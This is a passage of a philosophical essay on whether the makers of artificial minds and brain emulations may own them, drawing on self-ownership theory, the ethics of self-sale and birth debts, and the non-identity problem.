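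Posner's method also covers people who can't bargain beforehand. When a driver accidentally crushes someone's oranges, a court can estimate what each side stood to gain or lose and choose the result that a market would have reached. A court could try the same for a mind that doesn't exist yet, by imagining an auction for the right to its labour, but it would first have to decide how much the mind can bid. Letting the mind bid its future earnings assumes that those earnings belong to it, while limiting it to what it already has leaves it with nothing to bid, so it loses. Even if the mind could bid what it would earn if free, the maker would outbid it by $40,000.

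A maker could remove the uncertainty by changing what the mind wants. If the mind would sell its freedom for $70,000 and the maker can pay up to $100,000, the mind ends up as the maker's property no matter who first holds the right to control it. There is then a single efficient answer about who should control the mind, but it follows from a preference the maker chose. The initial right still determines whether the mind is paid the $70,000.

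### What remains once someone has chosen the baseline

Efficiency can still rule out some arrangements from every baseline, such as keeping ownership of a mind that could outbid its owner, or erasing one that could have repaid its debt. It can't rule out the plantation case from every baseline, where harsh treatment is profitable.

Once the starting rights are settled, the cost-benefit test can also compare terms. A society that lets makers own minds can ask whether an income share would waste less than slavery, or, if minds start out free, what it loses by protecting them. Heath (2026), in *What is the Price of Freedom for Workers?*, works through the second kind of question for human beings.

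Free workers can't sell themselves, and courts will seldom make them do work they have promised to do. Heath points out that this makes it hard for workers to get something now in return for future labour. The American military will pay a student's college fees in exchange for eight years of service because it can enforce the promise. Private firms don't make this offer because they can't enforce it. For the same reason, workers can't use their future labour as security for a loan. If a modern bank lent Agatha $100,000 on her promise to keep writing, it couldn't make her write.

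Under an English act of 1823, a worker who broke a labour contract could go to prison for up to three months, and some workers received hard labour for offences as slight as missing a day. Such threats made workers' promises more credible, and by Heath's reasoning they made some useful bargains possible. He treats the end of these threats as a source of market failure, though he expects most people to find the loss justified. Workers now have broad protection against claims by anyone who helped to develop their abilities, including employers, creditors and parents. A free created mind would need the same protection against its maker, and as a result some minds would never be built.

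Efficiency doesn't give a neutral reason for making the maker the owner. Hanson's account of the market, in which control goes to whoever can get the most value from a mind, describes what happens after the law lets makers sell that control. His broader defence of cost-benefit tests doesn't provide a neutral reason either. He argued that people should accept a policy that makes them lose some disputes, since they will probably gain from others. But a mind that loses the dispute over who owns it can't expect to make up the loss later, because anything it wins afterwards belongs to its owner.

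## Does self-ownership extend to a mind that someone else made?

Efficiency leaves open whether the maker of a new mind has to bargain with it for its labour. If the mind owns itself from its first moment, the maker does. But most defenders of self-ownership also believe that people own what they make from things they already own. A firm that buys materials, pays engineers and builds a mind therefore seems to own the mind for the same reason it would own a chair, in which case the mind doesn't own itself.

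The puzzle also applies to human beings, because other people made all of us. Steiner (2009), in *Left Libertarianism and the Ownership of Natural Resources*, takes it as a conceptual truth that nobody can be both an owner and someone else's property. So if makers own what they make, hardly anyone can own anything. For example, if a firm made one mind, which made a hundred more, each of which made another hundred, the firm would own all 10,101 minds.

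### Filmer's Adam and Locke's God

Sir Robert Filmer, a seventeenth-century royalist, accepted this conclusion. He argued that God gave Adam a father's power over all his descendants and that kings had inherited it. On this view, only the king owns himself. Franklin-Hall (2012), in *Creation and Authority*, explains that Filmer drew support from the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, who wrote in 1625 that parents acquire rights over their children by begetting them. Thomas Hobbes complained that writers treated this claim as self-evident. He held instead that a child consents to obey whoever could otherwise destroy it.

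Locke had a particular need to explain why parents don't own their children, because in his theory people come to own things by working on them. He replied to Filmer that someone who gives a thing doesn't always have a right to take it back. He also argued that God, rather than the parents, gives children life, since parents don't know how the parts of a living body fit together. But he allowed that someone who did give life to what had no being "might indeed have some pretense to destroy his own workmanship".

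Nozick found Locke's argument that parents don't own their children because they don't understand how children are made unconvincing. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he pointed out that a farmer who plants and waters seeds doesn't understand how trees grow either, yet Locke wanted the farmer to own the trees. Nor could Locke say that human nature rules out ownership, since he believed that God owns everyone. Nozick thought a follower of Locke had two promising options: to find something about persons that prevents their makers from owning them, or to find something in the rules for acquiring property that excludes the way parents make children.

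Franklin-Hall thinks Nozick misread Locke's argument. On Franklin-Hall's reading, Locke distinguished producing a thing from creating it. A producer rearranges matter that already exists and gets only the rights that natural law allows. A creator decides a thing's nature and purposes, and so determines the law itself. The farmer is only a producer and lacks a creator's unlimited power even over his wheat. He may own the wheat because natural law lets people use plants, but he may not own his son, because natural law makes rational beings equals, none of them made for another's use.

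The two readings give different results for a firm that makes minds. If Nozick is right about Locke, ownership depends on understanding. A firm that designed every part of a mind would own it, while a firm that scanned a brain and ran the copy without knowing why it worked would no more own it than a parent owns a child. It would be strange if better engineering made the mind less free. On Franklin-Hall's reading, even a very skilful firm would normally be a producer, and the mind would be its equal. He did ask, though, whether people who could design the nature of a rational being, through bioengineering or artificial intelligence, would gain a creator's rights. Locke could perhaps have replied that God made the engineers, so whatever they make is God's too, but this wouldn't help anyone who doesn't share his theology.

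### Okin's mothers

The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin argued in *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989) that Nozick's theory, which is founded on self-ownership, leaves nobody owning themselves. Nozick held that people own their bodies and talents, and therefore what they produce with them from materials they acquired fairly. A woman who receives sperm as a gift, or buys it, and nourishes a fetus with her own body produces a baby in this way. Under his theory, mothers would therefore own their babies, and everyone was once a baby.

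Readers of Okin disagree about how long a mother's ownership of her child would last. Hicks (2020), in *On Okin's critique of libertarianism*, takes Okin's argument to cover adult children and thinks that, if sound, it shows that self-ownership conflicts with acquiring property through labour. Andersson (2007), in *An Alleged Contradiction in Nozick's Entitlement Theory*, reads Okin as saying only that mothers own their children until the children can plan their own lives. Nozick tied rights to that ability, so on this reading his theory allows repugnant treatment of infants but doesn't contradict itself.

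Andersson then strengthens the argument by pointing out that fathers help to make children too, so both parents would be owners. Parents who owned a child from conception could also continue to own the adult and everything the adult produced, much as an employer owns what employees produce. This would contradict Nozick's belief that self-owners exist. It still wouldn't be a formal contradiction in the theory of property, which describes what self-owners may do without requiring that any exist.

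A factory that made a mind would have a stronger claim to own it than any parent has to own a child. Andersson, adapting an idea from the philosopher A. John Simmons, says that people acquire a thing by imposing their plan on it. Parents meet this condition only if they planned the conception. A factory chooses the design, buys every part, and hires engineers who have signed away any claim to the product. Critics of Okin can question whether pregnancy counts as labour and how much the father contributed, but those doubts don't apply to the factory.

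### Steiner's borrowed ingredient

Steiner's solution is that parents don't supply all of a child's ingredients themselves. They use genetic information inherited from creatures that were neither persons nor anyone's products. He classes this information as a natural resource, like land or oil. Parents' rights over the child therefore depend partly on whatever rule governs natural resources, and that rule can limit those rights, for example by ending them when the child becomes a moral agent.

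Steiner thought it would be a mistake simply to declare that everyone owns themselves, because if the work of bearing and raising a child gives parents no rights, people may ask why any other work creates rights. He also wanted parents to keep some authority for a while, because young children can't pay for the damage they do and someone else has to.

An emulation would still contain some of this natural inheritance, since genes helped build the brain that the firm scanned, but a mind designed from scratch might contain none. Steiner saw that synthetic genes raised a problem and adapted his argument to them in a 1999 essay. A defender could also point to other natural ingredients, since Steiner says that every made thing descends from natural resources, and a mind needs metal and energy to run. But a table is made from natural resources too. In Steiner's system, people who hold natural resources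 pay the value of those resources into a fund that everyone shares equally, and a carpenter who has paid for the wood can keep the table for good.

If the firm has paid for its metal in the same way, the materials don't explain why its title to the mind should expire while the carpenter's title to the table continues. The relevant difference is that the mind has become a moral agent. Steiner's answer therefore works for a fully paid-for mind only if being a moral agent can defeat the maker's claim.

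### What the mind is

This is the first of the two options Nozick left open. He didn't develop it, but he came close in a passage about raising animals for food. He wrote there that people, once they exist, have rights against their makers, even makers who created them in order to violate those rights.

Simmons, whom Andersson quotes, argues that someone who works hard to save an accident victim doesn't come to own the victim, because the victim is already free. Simmons says the same of parents. The comparison doesn't quite fit a firm that builds minds, however. The victim owned themselves before the rescuer arrived, whereas before a mind wakes there is only hardware and unfinished software, which the firm owns. If the mind owns itself once it wakes, the firm loses that property, and a defender of self-ownership should be able to explain why.

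Normally the owner of a tree owns its apples and the owner of a cow owns its calf. In *I, Me, Mine*, Woollard (2016) imagines cases in which such "fruits" turn out to be people. A farmer's cow learns English and decides to study philosophy at university. Scientists use materials from a privately owned laboratory to build a robot that is sentient and self-conscious and has its own idea of how it would like to live. Woollard finds it as absurd to say that the scientists own the robot's body as to say that parents own their children's bodies.

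These absurd results come from owning a cow or a laboratory, so they would remain even if we gave up the belief that people own their bodies. Woollard instead proposes that owners get the fruits of their property unless someone else has a stronger title. On this view, a person's title to their own body is stronger than anyone else's, except possibly one the person has freely given to someone else.

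Her reason is the special relation between people and their bodies. People act through their bodies, the world affects them mainly through their bodies, and how well their lives go depends largely on what happens to their bodies. Someone whose body was always at another person's disposal also couldn't be confident of finishing any long-term plan. All of this could be true of the robot, whoever paid for its parts. Ordinary property has exceptions too, since people can own a house in a historic district and still need permission to paint it. That offers a reply to a sceptic who suspects that Woollard invented her exception to avoid an awkward result.

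The argument is harder to apply to software, because a robot may keep one body for life, while an emulation might run on one rented machine today and another tomorrow. Woollard's reasons would give an emulation a strong claim to its own program and memories, which it needs wherever it runs, but a weaker claim to keep any particular machine.

### Minds that are still growing up

A factory might also make minds that begin as immature as infants. In *The Ethics of Liberty* (1982), Rothbard treated human children as potential self-owners whom parents hold in trust. He argued that parents may not injure a child, that the law shouldn't force them to feed it, and that the child gains full self-ownership by leaving home. A young mind on its maker's servers can't leave unless the maker lets it, so the maker could extend the trust forever. The test of full self-ownership for such a mind would have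 to be whether it could manage its own life if it were free to leave.

Steiner and Vallentyne disagree about what anyone owes the mind before then. Steiner thinks of a right as the power to insist on someone else's duty or waive it, and a small child can do neither. He suggests that parents who stunt a child's abilities might owe compensation to the adult that child becomes. Vallentyne, in *Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice*, describes a broader view in which rights protect interests as well as choices, so children and animals have them too. He warned in *Equality and the Duties of Procreators* (2001) that his approach called for "radical revision" of how people think about both. The broader view is more useful for a mind that can suffer but can't yet plan, because on Steiner's view a maker who tormented such a mind and then erased it would never have violated its rights.

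Other theories justify parental authority without appealing to ownership. According to Franklin-Hall, Locke thought that authority over an equal must serve the good of the person under it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Parenthood and Procreation* describes modern accounts on which parents have rights only to the extent that the child's welfare justifies them. Under these theories, a maker could teach and restrict a young mind for its own good, but couldn't put it to work to recover the cost of building it.

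Grotius recognised a stage between early childhood and independence, when a child who can reason but still lives at home must obey its parents only in matters that concern the household. Similarly, a capable mind that was still using its maker's machines might have to follow rules about power use and security without owing the maker any work.

### What a self-owning mind would owe its maker

A self-owning mind wouldn't have to repay the $400,000 that the firm in the first example spent on building it. *Translatio versus Concessio* (Ellerman 2005) describes an old defence of slavery based on something like a birth debt. Its defenders said that a child born to a slave owed the master a lifetime of labour in return for food and clothing, and they treated freeing a slave as early repayment. The child had never agreed to this exchange. Nozick argued more generally that nobody may give you something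 you didn't ask for, such as a book, and then take your money to pay for it. A new mind has an even stronger reason not to pay, since it had no chance to refuse.

An income share looks milder than a debt, because a mind that earns nothing pays nothing. Nozick described a similar arrangement in his "Tale of the Slave", a series of nine cases that begins with a brutal master and ends with a democracy. In the fifth case, the master lets his slaves work in the city for wages and takes three-sevenths of what they earn. He also reserves the right to forbid activities that threaten his return, such as mountain climbing. Investors with a share of a mind's income would have the same reason to restrict its activities. Nozick asked which step in the series made it no longer the tale of a slave, and few people will choose the step to the fifth case.

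The maker can reply that without the firm there would be no earnings to share. The philosophers Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel make a similar argument about taxes. They hold that people have no special claim to their pre-tax income, because they would earn very little without the government that taxes pay for. Brennan and van der Vossen answer that without government people might also live only 25 years instead of 85. If dependence on the state cancels a person's claim to their income, it should also cancel their claim to the extra sixty years, and the state could conscript their labour. A created mind would have no life at all without its maker, so if that fact justified taking part of its wages, it would also justify controlling how it spends all its time.

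Self-ownership rules out these claims, which rest on having made the mind. Whether it also rules out ordinary taxes depends on the version. Woollard's allows taxation and some legal duties to help others, while people usually take full self-ownership to forbid both. On Steiner's version, a new mind might start life with money, because everyone is entitled to an equal share of the value of natural resources. If those resources were worth $1 billion and there were 10,000 people, each would get $100,000. If factories then made another 10,000 minds, an equal share would fall to $50,000. Existing people would then have a complaint against the factories that they don't have under ordinary self-ownership.

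The maker also may not confine, alter or punish the mind. But the right to be left alone won't keep a mind running. Nozick held that nobody has a right to something if providing it requires using other people's property, and noted that even a self-owner has to acquire food. Suppose the firm gives up every claim on its mind but owns the only machine that can run it, and the mind has $450,000 left after its running costs. If the firm charges an extra $440,000 in rent, the mind keeps $10,000, which is less than the $30,000 it would have kept with a birth debt of $420,000.

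Freedom from debt would therefore be worth little to such a mind unless its maker also had a duty to support it. Rothbard's view of parents suggests that he would have rejected this duty, but there are good arguments for it. Locke held that people in extreme want are entitled to part of another's plenty. Nozick observed that by denying that parents make their children, Locke lost one reason for holding parents responsible for their children's care. A factory does make its minds, so that reason applies to it.

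A duty to act can follow from another person's right to be left alone. Long (2019), in *Getting Self-Ownership in View*, gives the example of a driver who must steer to avoid running someone over. A firm that starts a mind on its own machine and then cuts the power is more like that driver than like a stranger who declines to give to charity. At a minimum, the firm should probably keep the mind running, at a fair price, until the mind can find and pay for another host.

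This support would add to the firm's costs, so some minds would not be built, just as protecting children's wages can reduce births. Self-ownership doesn't rule this out, because it includes no right to be made. It also doesn't determine which minds to make. A donor who claims nothing afterwards may make any number of minds, for good or silly reasons.

### Could a free mind sell itself?

A self-owning mind can hire itself out, and on some views it can also sell itself. Ellerman quotes Nozick's opinion that a free system would let a person sell themselves into slavery. The Spanish philosopher Francisco Suárez argued in 1612 that people can sell their liberty because they are its masters. Locke denied that anyone could give another person the power to kill them at will, since he thought nobody has that power over their own life. But he accepted that people could sell themselves into what he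 called "drudgery", in which the master's power has limits.

Ellerman cites an Old Testament law under which a Hebrew slave went free in the seventh year. If the slave said he loved his master and wanted to stay, the master pierced his ear and kept him forever. If modern law enforced such choices, a factory could make minds that would always ask to stay.

Ellerman argues that nobody can sell themselves, even willingly. If I lend you my shovel, you decide how to use it and you alone are responsible for what you do with it. I can't transfer my actions to you that way. If I agree to do whatever you say, I still have to decide to follow each order, and if you order me to rob a bank, we both go to prison. Courts had to recognise this under slavery. Before the Civil War, an Alabama court treated slaves as persons when they committed crimes and as things in civil matters. In Ellerman's view, enforcing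 a self-sale means pretending that a person has become a thing.

Ellerman thinks the same objection condemns ordinary employment, which will make many readers suspect that it goes too far. The law can also enforce a promise to obey without pretending that anyone is a thing. For example, a soldier who has signed up for eight years can't just quit, but is still responsible for any crime they commit. The argument also depends on facts about human beings that might not hold for created minds. If engineers could write decisions directly into a mind, its owner might control its actions as completely as a person controls a shovel. Ellerman's argument would then give the mind little protection, unless he could show that such control left no person there to own.

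Long reaches a similar conclusion with an argument that doesn't depend on how easily others can control a mind. If I own myself, everyone else has an obligation not to interfere with my decisions about myself, but that doesn't imply that I have the power to cancel the obligation. Long thinks people come to own external things by making them part of their projects, and give them up by separating the things from themselves. People can't give up ownership of themselves this way, because they can't be separated from themselves.

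Long still allows contracts for labour. If I pay you $50 to mow my lawn and you don't do it, I can recover the $50 plus damages, but I can't make you mow. Suppose a mind sells itself for $70,000 and walks out a year later. It owes the buyer the $70,000 plus damages. If it can't pay, the buyer can't force it to work, because he considers forced labour a much greater intrusion than the loss of money. The buyer must wait until the mind chooses to earn something, and may then take only a reasonable part of it.

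This argument protects created minds better than Ellerman's does, but it relies on Long's view that all property is an extension of the self. Anyone who thinks self-ownership is a bundle of rights that includes the right to sell oneself can reject the argument. They would then have to accept that a factory can own almost any mind if it first designs that mind to consent to being owned.

### When the original agrees and the copy serves

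Emulations raise a further problem, because one person could sign a contract and another could wake up bound by it. Suppose a tax lawyer called Nora lets a firm scan her brain, which does her no harm. The firm pays her $200,000, and in return she agrees that her copy will work for the firm for ten years without pay. The copy wakes up with a clear memory of signing.

Whether the copy has to serve depends on whether it counts as the person who made the promise and whether anyone can transfer ownership of themselves.

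| | People can sell themselves | People can't sell themselves |
|---|---|---|
| The copy is Nora continuing in another form | The copy has made a binding promise | The copy may quit, and the firm can only ask for money |
| The copy is a new person | The copy never promised anything | The copy never promised anything |

If the copy is a new person, Nora is like a parent who has signed away a child. She can let the firm use information about her brain, which is hers to give, but she can't give the firm ownership of the resulting person, because under Woollard's rule only that person could transfer it. The firm's case is strongest if the copy is just as much Nora as the woman who walked out of the clinic, because the firm can then argue that the copy is bound by an agreement she made herself.

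Even someone who accepts both that view and self-sale should hesitate, because the bargain separates the payment from the work. Someone who sells themselves in the ordinary way at least receives the price, but here one Nora gets $200,000 and the other does ten years of unpaid work. If the contract lets the firm make a thousand copies, the firm gets 10,000 years of labour from one signature, though Nora had only one life to sell. The case would be much closer to an ordinary self-sale if the scan destroyed her brain, as Hanson expected the first scans to do, and the firm paid the money to a single copy.

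Under Long's account of contracts, Nora received the $200,000 on condition that the copy would work for ten years. If the copy quits, the firm can ask Nora for its money back. The copy owes nothing because it received none of the money. A careful firm would pay Nora a year at a time while the copy kept working.

Nora's agreement is still evidence of what her copy will want. A copy that wakes minutes after she signed will probably want what she wanted, especially if the job is short. The firm could ask the copy when it wakes whether it wants the job, employ it if it says yes, and leave it free to quit later. But a yes is weak evidence of consent if the firm will switch off any copy that refuses. Hobbes thought a prisoner of war who promised obedience to escape death had made a valid covenant, and Ellerman describes how Hobbes used that idea to justify slavery. To get better consent than the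 prisoner's, the firm would have to keep copies that refused running until they found other work. If one copy in twenty refused and each refuser cost $100,000 to support, that would add an average of $5,000 to the cost of each copy the firm made.

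## Is a mind wronged by being made as property if it is glad to exist?

A maker may be unable to show that building a mind makes it property, or that the mind agreed to serve. The maker can still argue that the mind has no complaint, because it is glad to be alive and would never have lived if nobody could own it. Philosophers have debated this defence since the early 1980s, mostly through a case about human parents.

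### Kavka's slave child

Kavka (1982), in *The Paradox of Future Individuals*, imagined a wealthy man who pays a couple $50,000 under a binding contract to conceive a child and hand it over at birth as a slave. In the version Kazez (2010) tells in *The Ethics of Procreation*, the couple want the money for a yacht. It helps their case that the master turns out to be fairly enlightened and that the slave grows up saying he doesn't wish he had never been born.

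Kavka called the couple's conduct "outrageous", but it is hard to say what they did to the child. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains that even a split-second delay in conception would probably let a different sperm reach the egg. If the couple had refused the contract and had a child anyway, they would almost certainly have had a different child. The non-identity problem is the difficulty of saying that an act wrongs someone who would not have existed without it and whose life is worth living. The couple's defence has four premises:

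1. If the couple had not signed the contract, this child would never have existed.
2. The child's life is worth living, and the child prefers it to never having existed.
3. An act harms someone only if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been.
4. An act that doesn't harm someone doesn't wrong them.

It follows that the couple didn't wrong the child. To show that they did nothing wrong at all, a defender would have to add that they harmed nobody else and that every wrong act wrongs somebody. A firm that builds a mind in order to own it can use the same argument.

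The first premise is nearly certain for human beings because each conception depends so heavily on chance. A firm, however, can store a finished design and start it on Monday as property or on Tuesday as a free mind. The program, memories and character would be the same on either day, and most people would probably say that the same mind had woken up on different terms. If this mind would never have existed without ownership, that is because the firm would have left it in storage, which might be due to its budget or just its preference.

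The second premise sets a low bar, because Kazez took "worth living" to mean only that the slave isn't better off dead. She doubted that such a small surplus of good over bad could justify causing the bad. Suppose a parent who skips their medicine alternates between being wildly fun and wildly nasty, and the children end up with one more minute of fun than of misery. That extra minute hardly makes it right to skip the medicine. A reader named Dominic objected that this counts the bad twice, since a life is worth living only if its good already outweighs its bad. Dominic added that dentists frighten and hurt children for the children's own benefit. But the dentist had no painless way to fill the tooth, whereas the parent could have given the same children a better time by taking the medicine. So it matters whether the same slave could have had a better life.

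The defence also depends on comparing living with never living. The philosopher David Heyd thinks no such comparison makes sense, and concludes that creating someone can't harm them even if their life is dreadful. A maker who relied on Heyd could deny having harmed the mind by creating it, but could no longer claim to have benefited it.

### Gold from the sky

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin argues that people can be harmed without being left worse off overall. In her example from 1999, a rich man drops gold bars from a plane as gifts, and one of them hits somebody below. That person has been harmed even if the gold more than makes up for the injury. Shiffrin contrasts this with a rescuer who has to break an unconscious person's arm to save them from something worse. The rescuer can go ahead without consent because the person is already in danger. The man in the plane is offering people a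 bonus, so he shouldn't injure them to deliver it unless they agree.

Making a mind is more like dropping gold than like a rescue, because a mind that nobody makes isn't in any danger. According to Woollard's review, the philosopher Rivka Weinberg holds the related view that future children have no interest in existing but a significant interest in avoiding harm, so having children is morally much riskier than people tend to think.

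On Shiffrin's view, a firm that makes a slave imposes a grave harm to deliver a benefit that nobody needed. Charging the mind a birth debt also looks wrong, just as it would be wrong for the man in the plane to bill people for the gold. Even ordinary parents expose a child to pain, illness and death without its consent. Shiffrin thinks this makes parenthood morally hazardous, though she does not condemn it, and that parents may owe their children something for the burdens that come with life. If that is right, the maker starts out owing the mind, rather than the mind owing its maker. Chambers notes in *A Non-Solution to the Non-Identity Problem* that arguments from harm need not rule out having children, but they do cast doubt on the assumption that life is a "gift".

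Critics ask how someone whose life is going as well as it possibly could can have been harmed. They also worry about blurring the difference between a surgeon who opens a chest to repair the heart and someone who opens one for no reason. Other philosophers therefore set a threshold. Eduardo Rivera-López holds that creating a child is a harm if the child's quality of life will fall below some normal level. Bonnie Steinbock says that creating a child is unfair to it unless its life holds a reasonable promise of things such as pleasure, learning and relationships. A contented slave with friends and interesting work might pass both tests. A test that every slave failed would have to require freedom itself, and it would then protect a right more than a level of well-being.

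### Rights that gladness doesn't waive

An act can wrong a person and still leave them better off. The philosopher James Woodward used the example of a ticket agent who refuses to sell Smith a seat because of Smith's race, after which the plane crashes and kills everyone aboard. The agent wronged Smith even though the refusal saved Smith's life, which counts against the premise that an act wrongs people only if it harms them. Likewise, if everyone has a right not to be a slave, the couple can violate the child's right without making the child worse off.

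Archard (2004), in *Wrongful Life*, gives an argument for extending such rights to people who don't exist yet. I violate a girl's right if I knowingly and avoidably put her in a situation where she can't enjoy it. If I bring a child into existence knowing that she won't be able to enjoy the right, I have put her in such a situation.

Derek Parfit, whose book *Reasons and Persons* made the non-identity problem famous, doubted that an act can violate a person's rights in any way that matters if the person doesn't regret the act. Perhaps we can assume that the person waives the right, much as we do when a surgeon performs urgent open-heart surgery on an unconscious patient.

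But the patient will probably wake up glad of the whole operation, including the cut, whereas the slave may be glad to be alive and still hate being owned. If asked, he will say that he doesn't wish he had never existed, but that he would rather be free. The second answer is the one that bears on whether he waives his right to freedom, and once he can talk, nobody has to guess it. The philosopher David Velleman makes much the same point when he says that a child who is glad to have been born hasn't waived "his birthright".

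A harder objection is that such rights would make too many people wrongdoers. Kazez noticed that Kavka never discussed real slaves, many of whom had children. A couple who cannot escape slavery know that any child they have will be a slave, so they would seem to violate the same right as the couple who wanted a yacht. Kazez first took it as given that these parents did nothing wrong, but later wondered whether having children in slavery was defensible or only understandable.

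### Creating someone merely as a means

Kavka's own solution distinguishes the two couples by how they use their power to create people. Immanuel Kant held that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. Kavka extended this rule to forbid treating a person's creation merely as a means. The first couple conceive someone to pay for a yacht, and nothing in their plan is for that person's sake. The enslaved couple want a child to love and bring up, so they do not break the rule.

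A firm that makes a slave for sale clearly breaks Kavka's rule. A firm that charges a modest birth debt is a closer case. It makes the mind for profit, but if it also sets payments the mind can manage and leaves it to run its own life, it isn't treating the mind's creation merely as a means. Parents have mixed motives too, since most hope a child will make them happy. Cholbi (2017), writing on the website AskPhilosophers, explains that Kant's rule protects "humanity", which philosophers usually take to mean the capacity to choose one's own goals. Parents who have a child for their own happiness can still raise it to choose its own goals. A slave owner suppresses that choice, as does a lender who sets payments so high that only one job will cover them.

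Kazez thought of a case that Kavka's rule misses. Suppose all children born in one state become slaves at 18, while those born in the next state stay free. A couple visiting the slave state want a child, have no contraception with them, and conceive there instead of waiting until they get home. They aren't using the child for anything, but they still seem to have done something wrong. A hobbyist would be making the same mistake by creating a mind, out of affection, in a country where the authorities would seize and sell it.

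Kavka also considered whether the couple exploit the child, an idea Hallie Liberto developed in 2014. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, on this account the couple treat a future person unfairly compared with existing people. The enslaved parents gain no unfair advantage from their child, so they aren't exploiting the child.

We can roughly judge a birth debt by comparing it with the loans available to existing people. Suppose a free adult with the same prospects as the new mind could borrow $400,000 and would have to repay $420,000. A firm that charges the mind $420,000 is treating it much as lenders treat anyone else. If the firm charges $490,000, it is taking advantage of a mind that couldn't shop around. This assumes that charging a mind for its own construction is acceptable.

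### Parfit's comparison of outcomes

Parfit drew a more radical lesson from the non-identity problem. He rejected the idea that "what is bad must be bad for someone", so he could criticise a choice without finding anyone with a complaint. In one of his examples, a 14-year-old girl has a child when she could have waited several years and given a different child a better start. He thought it would have been better if she had waited, even though her actual child's life is worth living.

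Parfit considered a simple principle that covers cases like hers. If the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than the people who could have lived instead. By this principle, if a factory has one machine and uses it to run a slave when it could have run a different, happier mind, the result is worse. A birth debt makes the result worse only insofar as it leaves the mind worse off than another mind that could have been made instead. Applied strictly, though, the principle would be hard for ordinary parents to meet. Kazez thought it clear that couples using IVF don't have to improve their embryos merely because better-off children are possible.

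The principle also doesn't apply to the choice between making one slave and making nobody, because the number of people differs. Adding up well-being does give an answer, but it can favour making slaves. Suppose a firm can make 10 free minds whose lives each have a value of 80, or 100 owned minds whose lives are barely pleasant and each have a value of 9. The totals are 800 and 900, so the owned minds have the higher total. Enough lives that are barely worth living can always add up to more than a smaller number of excellent lives. Parfit called this result repugnant and never found a theory that avoided it and also explained the non-identity cases.

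### Boonin accepts the conclusion

Boonin (2019), in *Solving the Non-Identity Problem*, by contrast, accepts the defence. His main example is Wilma, who will have a blind child if she conceives now. If she first takes a tiny pill for two months, she will have a different child, who can see. She conceives now. Most people think this is wrong, but Boonin thinks it isn't. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Non-Identity Problem and the Ethics of Future People*, he spends five chapters of his 2014 book arguing that every attempt to reject one of the premises fails. In the last chapter, he argues that the conclusion fits common-sense morality better than it seems to.

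He argues that people misjudge these cases because they are so unusual. When someone is badly off, usually somebody or something has made them worse off than they could have been. That isn't true of Wilma's child, but people find this hard to keep in mind, so they see a wrong where there is none. But philosophers have kept it in mind for forty years, and many of them still think the slave child's parents did wrong.

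Boonin's view would excuse the couple for conceiving the child and a firm for making a mind that starts life in debt. It also leaves ordinary parents with almost nothing to worry about. Roberts (2019), in *Why Wear Blinders?*, spells out two conditions: the new person would not have existed without the choice, and the choice harms nobody else. A firm that persuaded a legislature to treat all manufactured minds as property, to profit from making more of them, would harm any that were already free and so fail the second condition. Boonin also limits his conclusion to lives that are no worse than no life at all.

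### Making a mind and keeping it

Even if Boonin is right, he has excused only the couple for conceiving the child, not the master for keeping him enslaved. The child exists because the couple conceived him when they did, but he would continue to exist if the master freed him.

A man born into slavery would still exist if his master let him go, so the master cannot justify keeping him by saying that he would otherwise never have existed. He is worse off as a slave than he would be if freed, and the master is therefore harming him in the ordinary sense. The same is true of a firm once its mind wakes, and the firm's decision to keep the mind needs a new justification each day.

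The firm may answer that the two choices come as a package, since nobody will build the next mind if courts free this one. The firm is then asking the court to keep one mind in slavery for the sake of minds that don't exist. But its original defence was that an act is wrong only if somebody can complain of it. By that standard, failing to make the next mind wrongs nobody, while keeping this one in slavery wrongs it. The firm therefore can't consistently appeal to the interests of minds that may never exist. Somebody who thinks that extra happy lives are good in themselves can consistently make the package argument, but then has to deal with the case in which 100 barely pleasant lives outweigh 10 excellent ones.

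The couple's contract doesn't give the master a right to own the child either, because the child's liberty wasn't the couple's to give away. If people have rights against their makers, as Nozick held, a later buyer can't have a stronger claim to them than their makers did.

### Three options before the mind exists

A maker can choose not to make a mind, to make one and own it, or to make one and let it run its own life. Hanson claims that the alternative to ownership is no mind, but this is true only if the maker can't afford the third option.

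Suppose a mind brings in $300,000 above its running costs if its owner decides how hard it works, and $240,000 if it decides for itself. In this table, a "free" mind runs its own life but repays its maker.

| Cost of building | Not made | Made and owned | Made and free, with a birth debt | Is "no mind at all" the only alternative to ownership? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | Nobody gains or loses | Maker gains $100,000 | Mind owes $210,000, so maker gains $10,000 and mind keeps $30,000 | No |
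| $260,000 | Nobody gains or loses | Maker gains $40,000 | Maker loses $20,000 even if it takes everything | Yes, unless someone will bear the loss |
| $260,000, and a donor gives $40,000 if the mind is free | Nobody gains or loses | Maker gains $40,000 | Mind owes $230,000, so maker gains $10,000 and mind keeps $10,000 | No |

If the mind costs $200,000 to build, a maker who says "it was this or nothing" simply preferred another $90,000 to the mind's freedom. If the mind costs $260,000, the claim is true of a firm that can't survive a $20,000 loss, but a billionaire could easily cover that loss, just as Kavka's couple could have done without a yacht.

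Philosophers disagree about whether a preference of this kind is enough for the defence. Some of what Heyd wrote suggests that it is. On his view, the people we might create have no moral status while we are still free not to create them, so a maker that was free not to create a mind doesn't wrong it by choosing worse terms. But Boonin's argument applies only if the drawback is unavoidable for that particular person. Tilsley makes the requirement explicit in a thesis on the ethics of procreation, saying that bringing someone into existence doesn't wrong them if their life is somewhat worth living and their lifetime well-being is as high as it could have been.

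Heyd's position is hard to accept when the mind is already finished and in storage. It would let a firm leave the mind with a pointless, painful defect that cost nothing to remove, as long as the firm could also have thrown the design away. Tilsley's condition rules that out, and it rules out enslaving a mind that cost $200,000 to build. But read literally, it also implies that a firm does wrong if it charges $210,000 when it could have charged $209,000, and that parents do wrong if they could have done slightly more for the same child. A more workable rule would be that makers do wrong if they could have prevented a serious burden without unreasonable sacrifice. Ordinary parents and a firm with a small margin would rarely break that rule.

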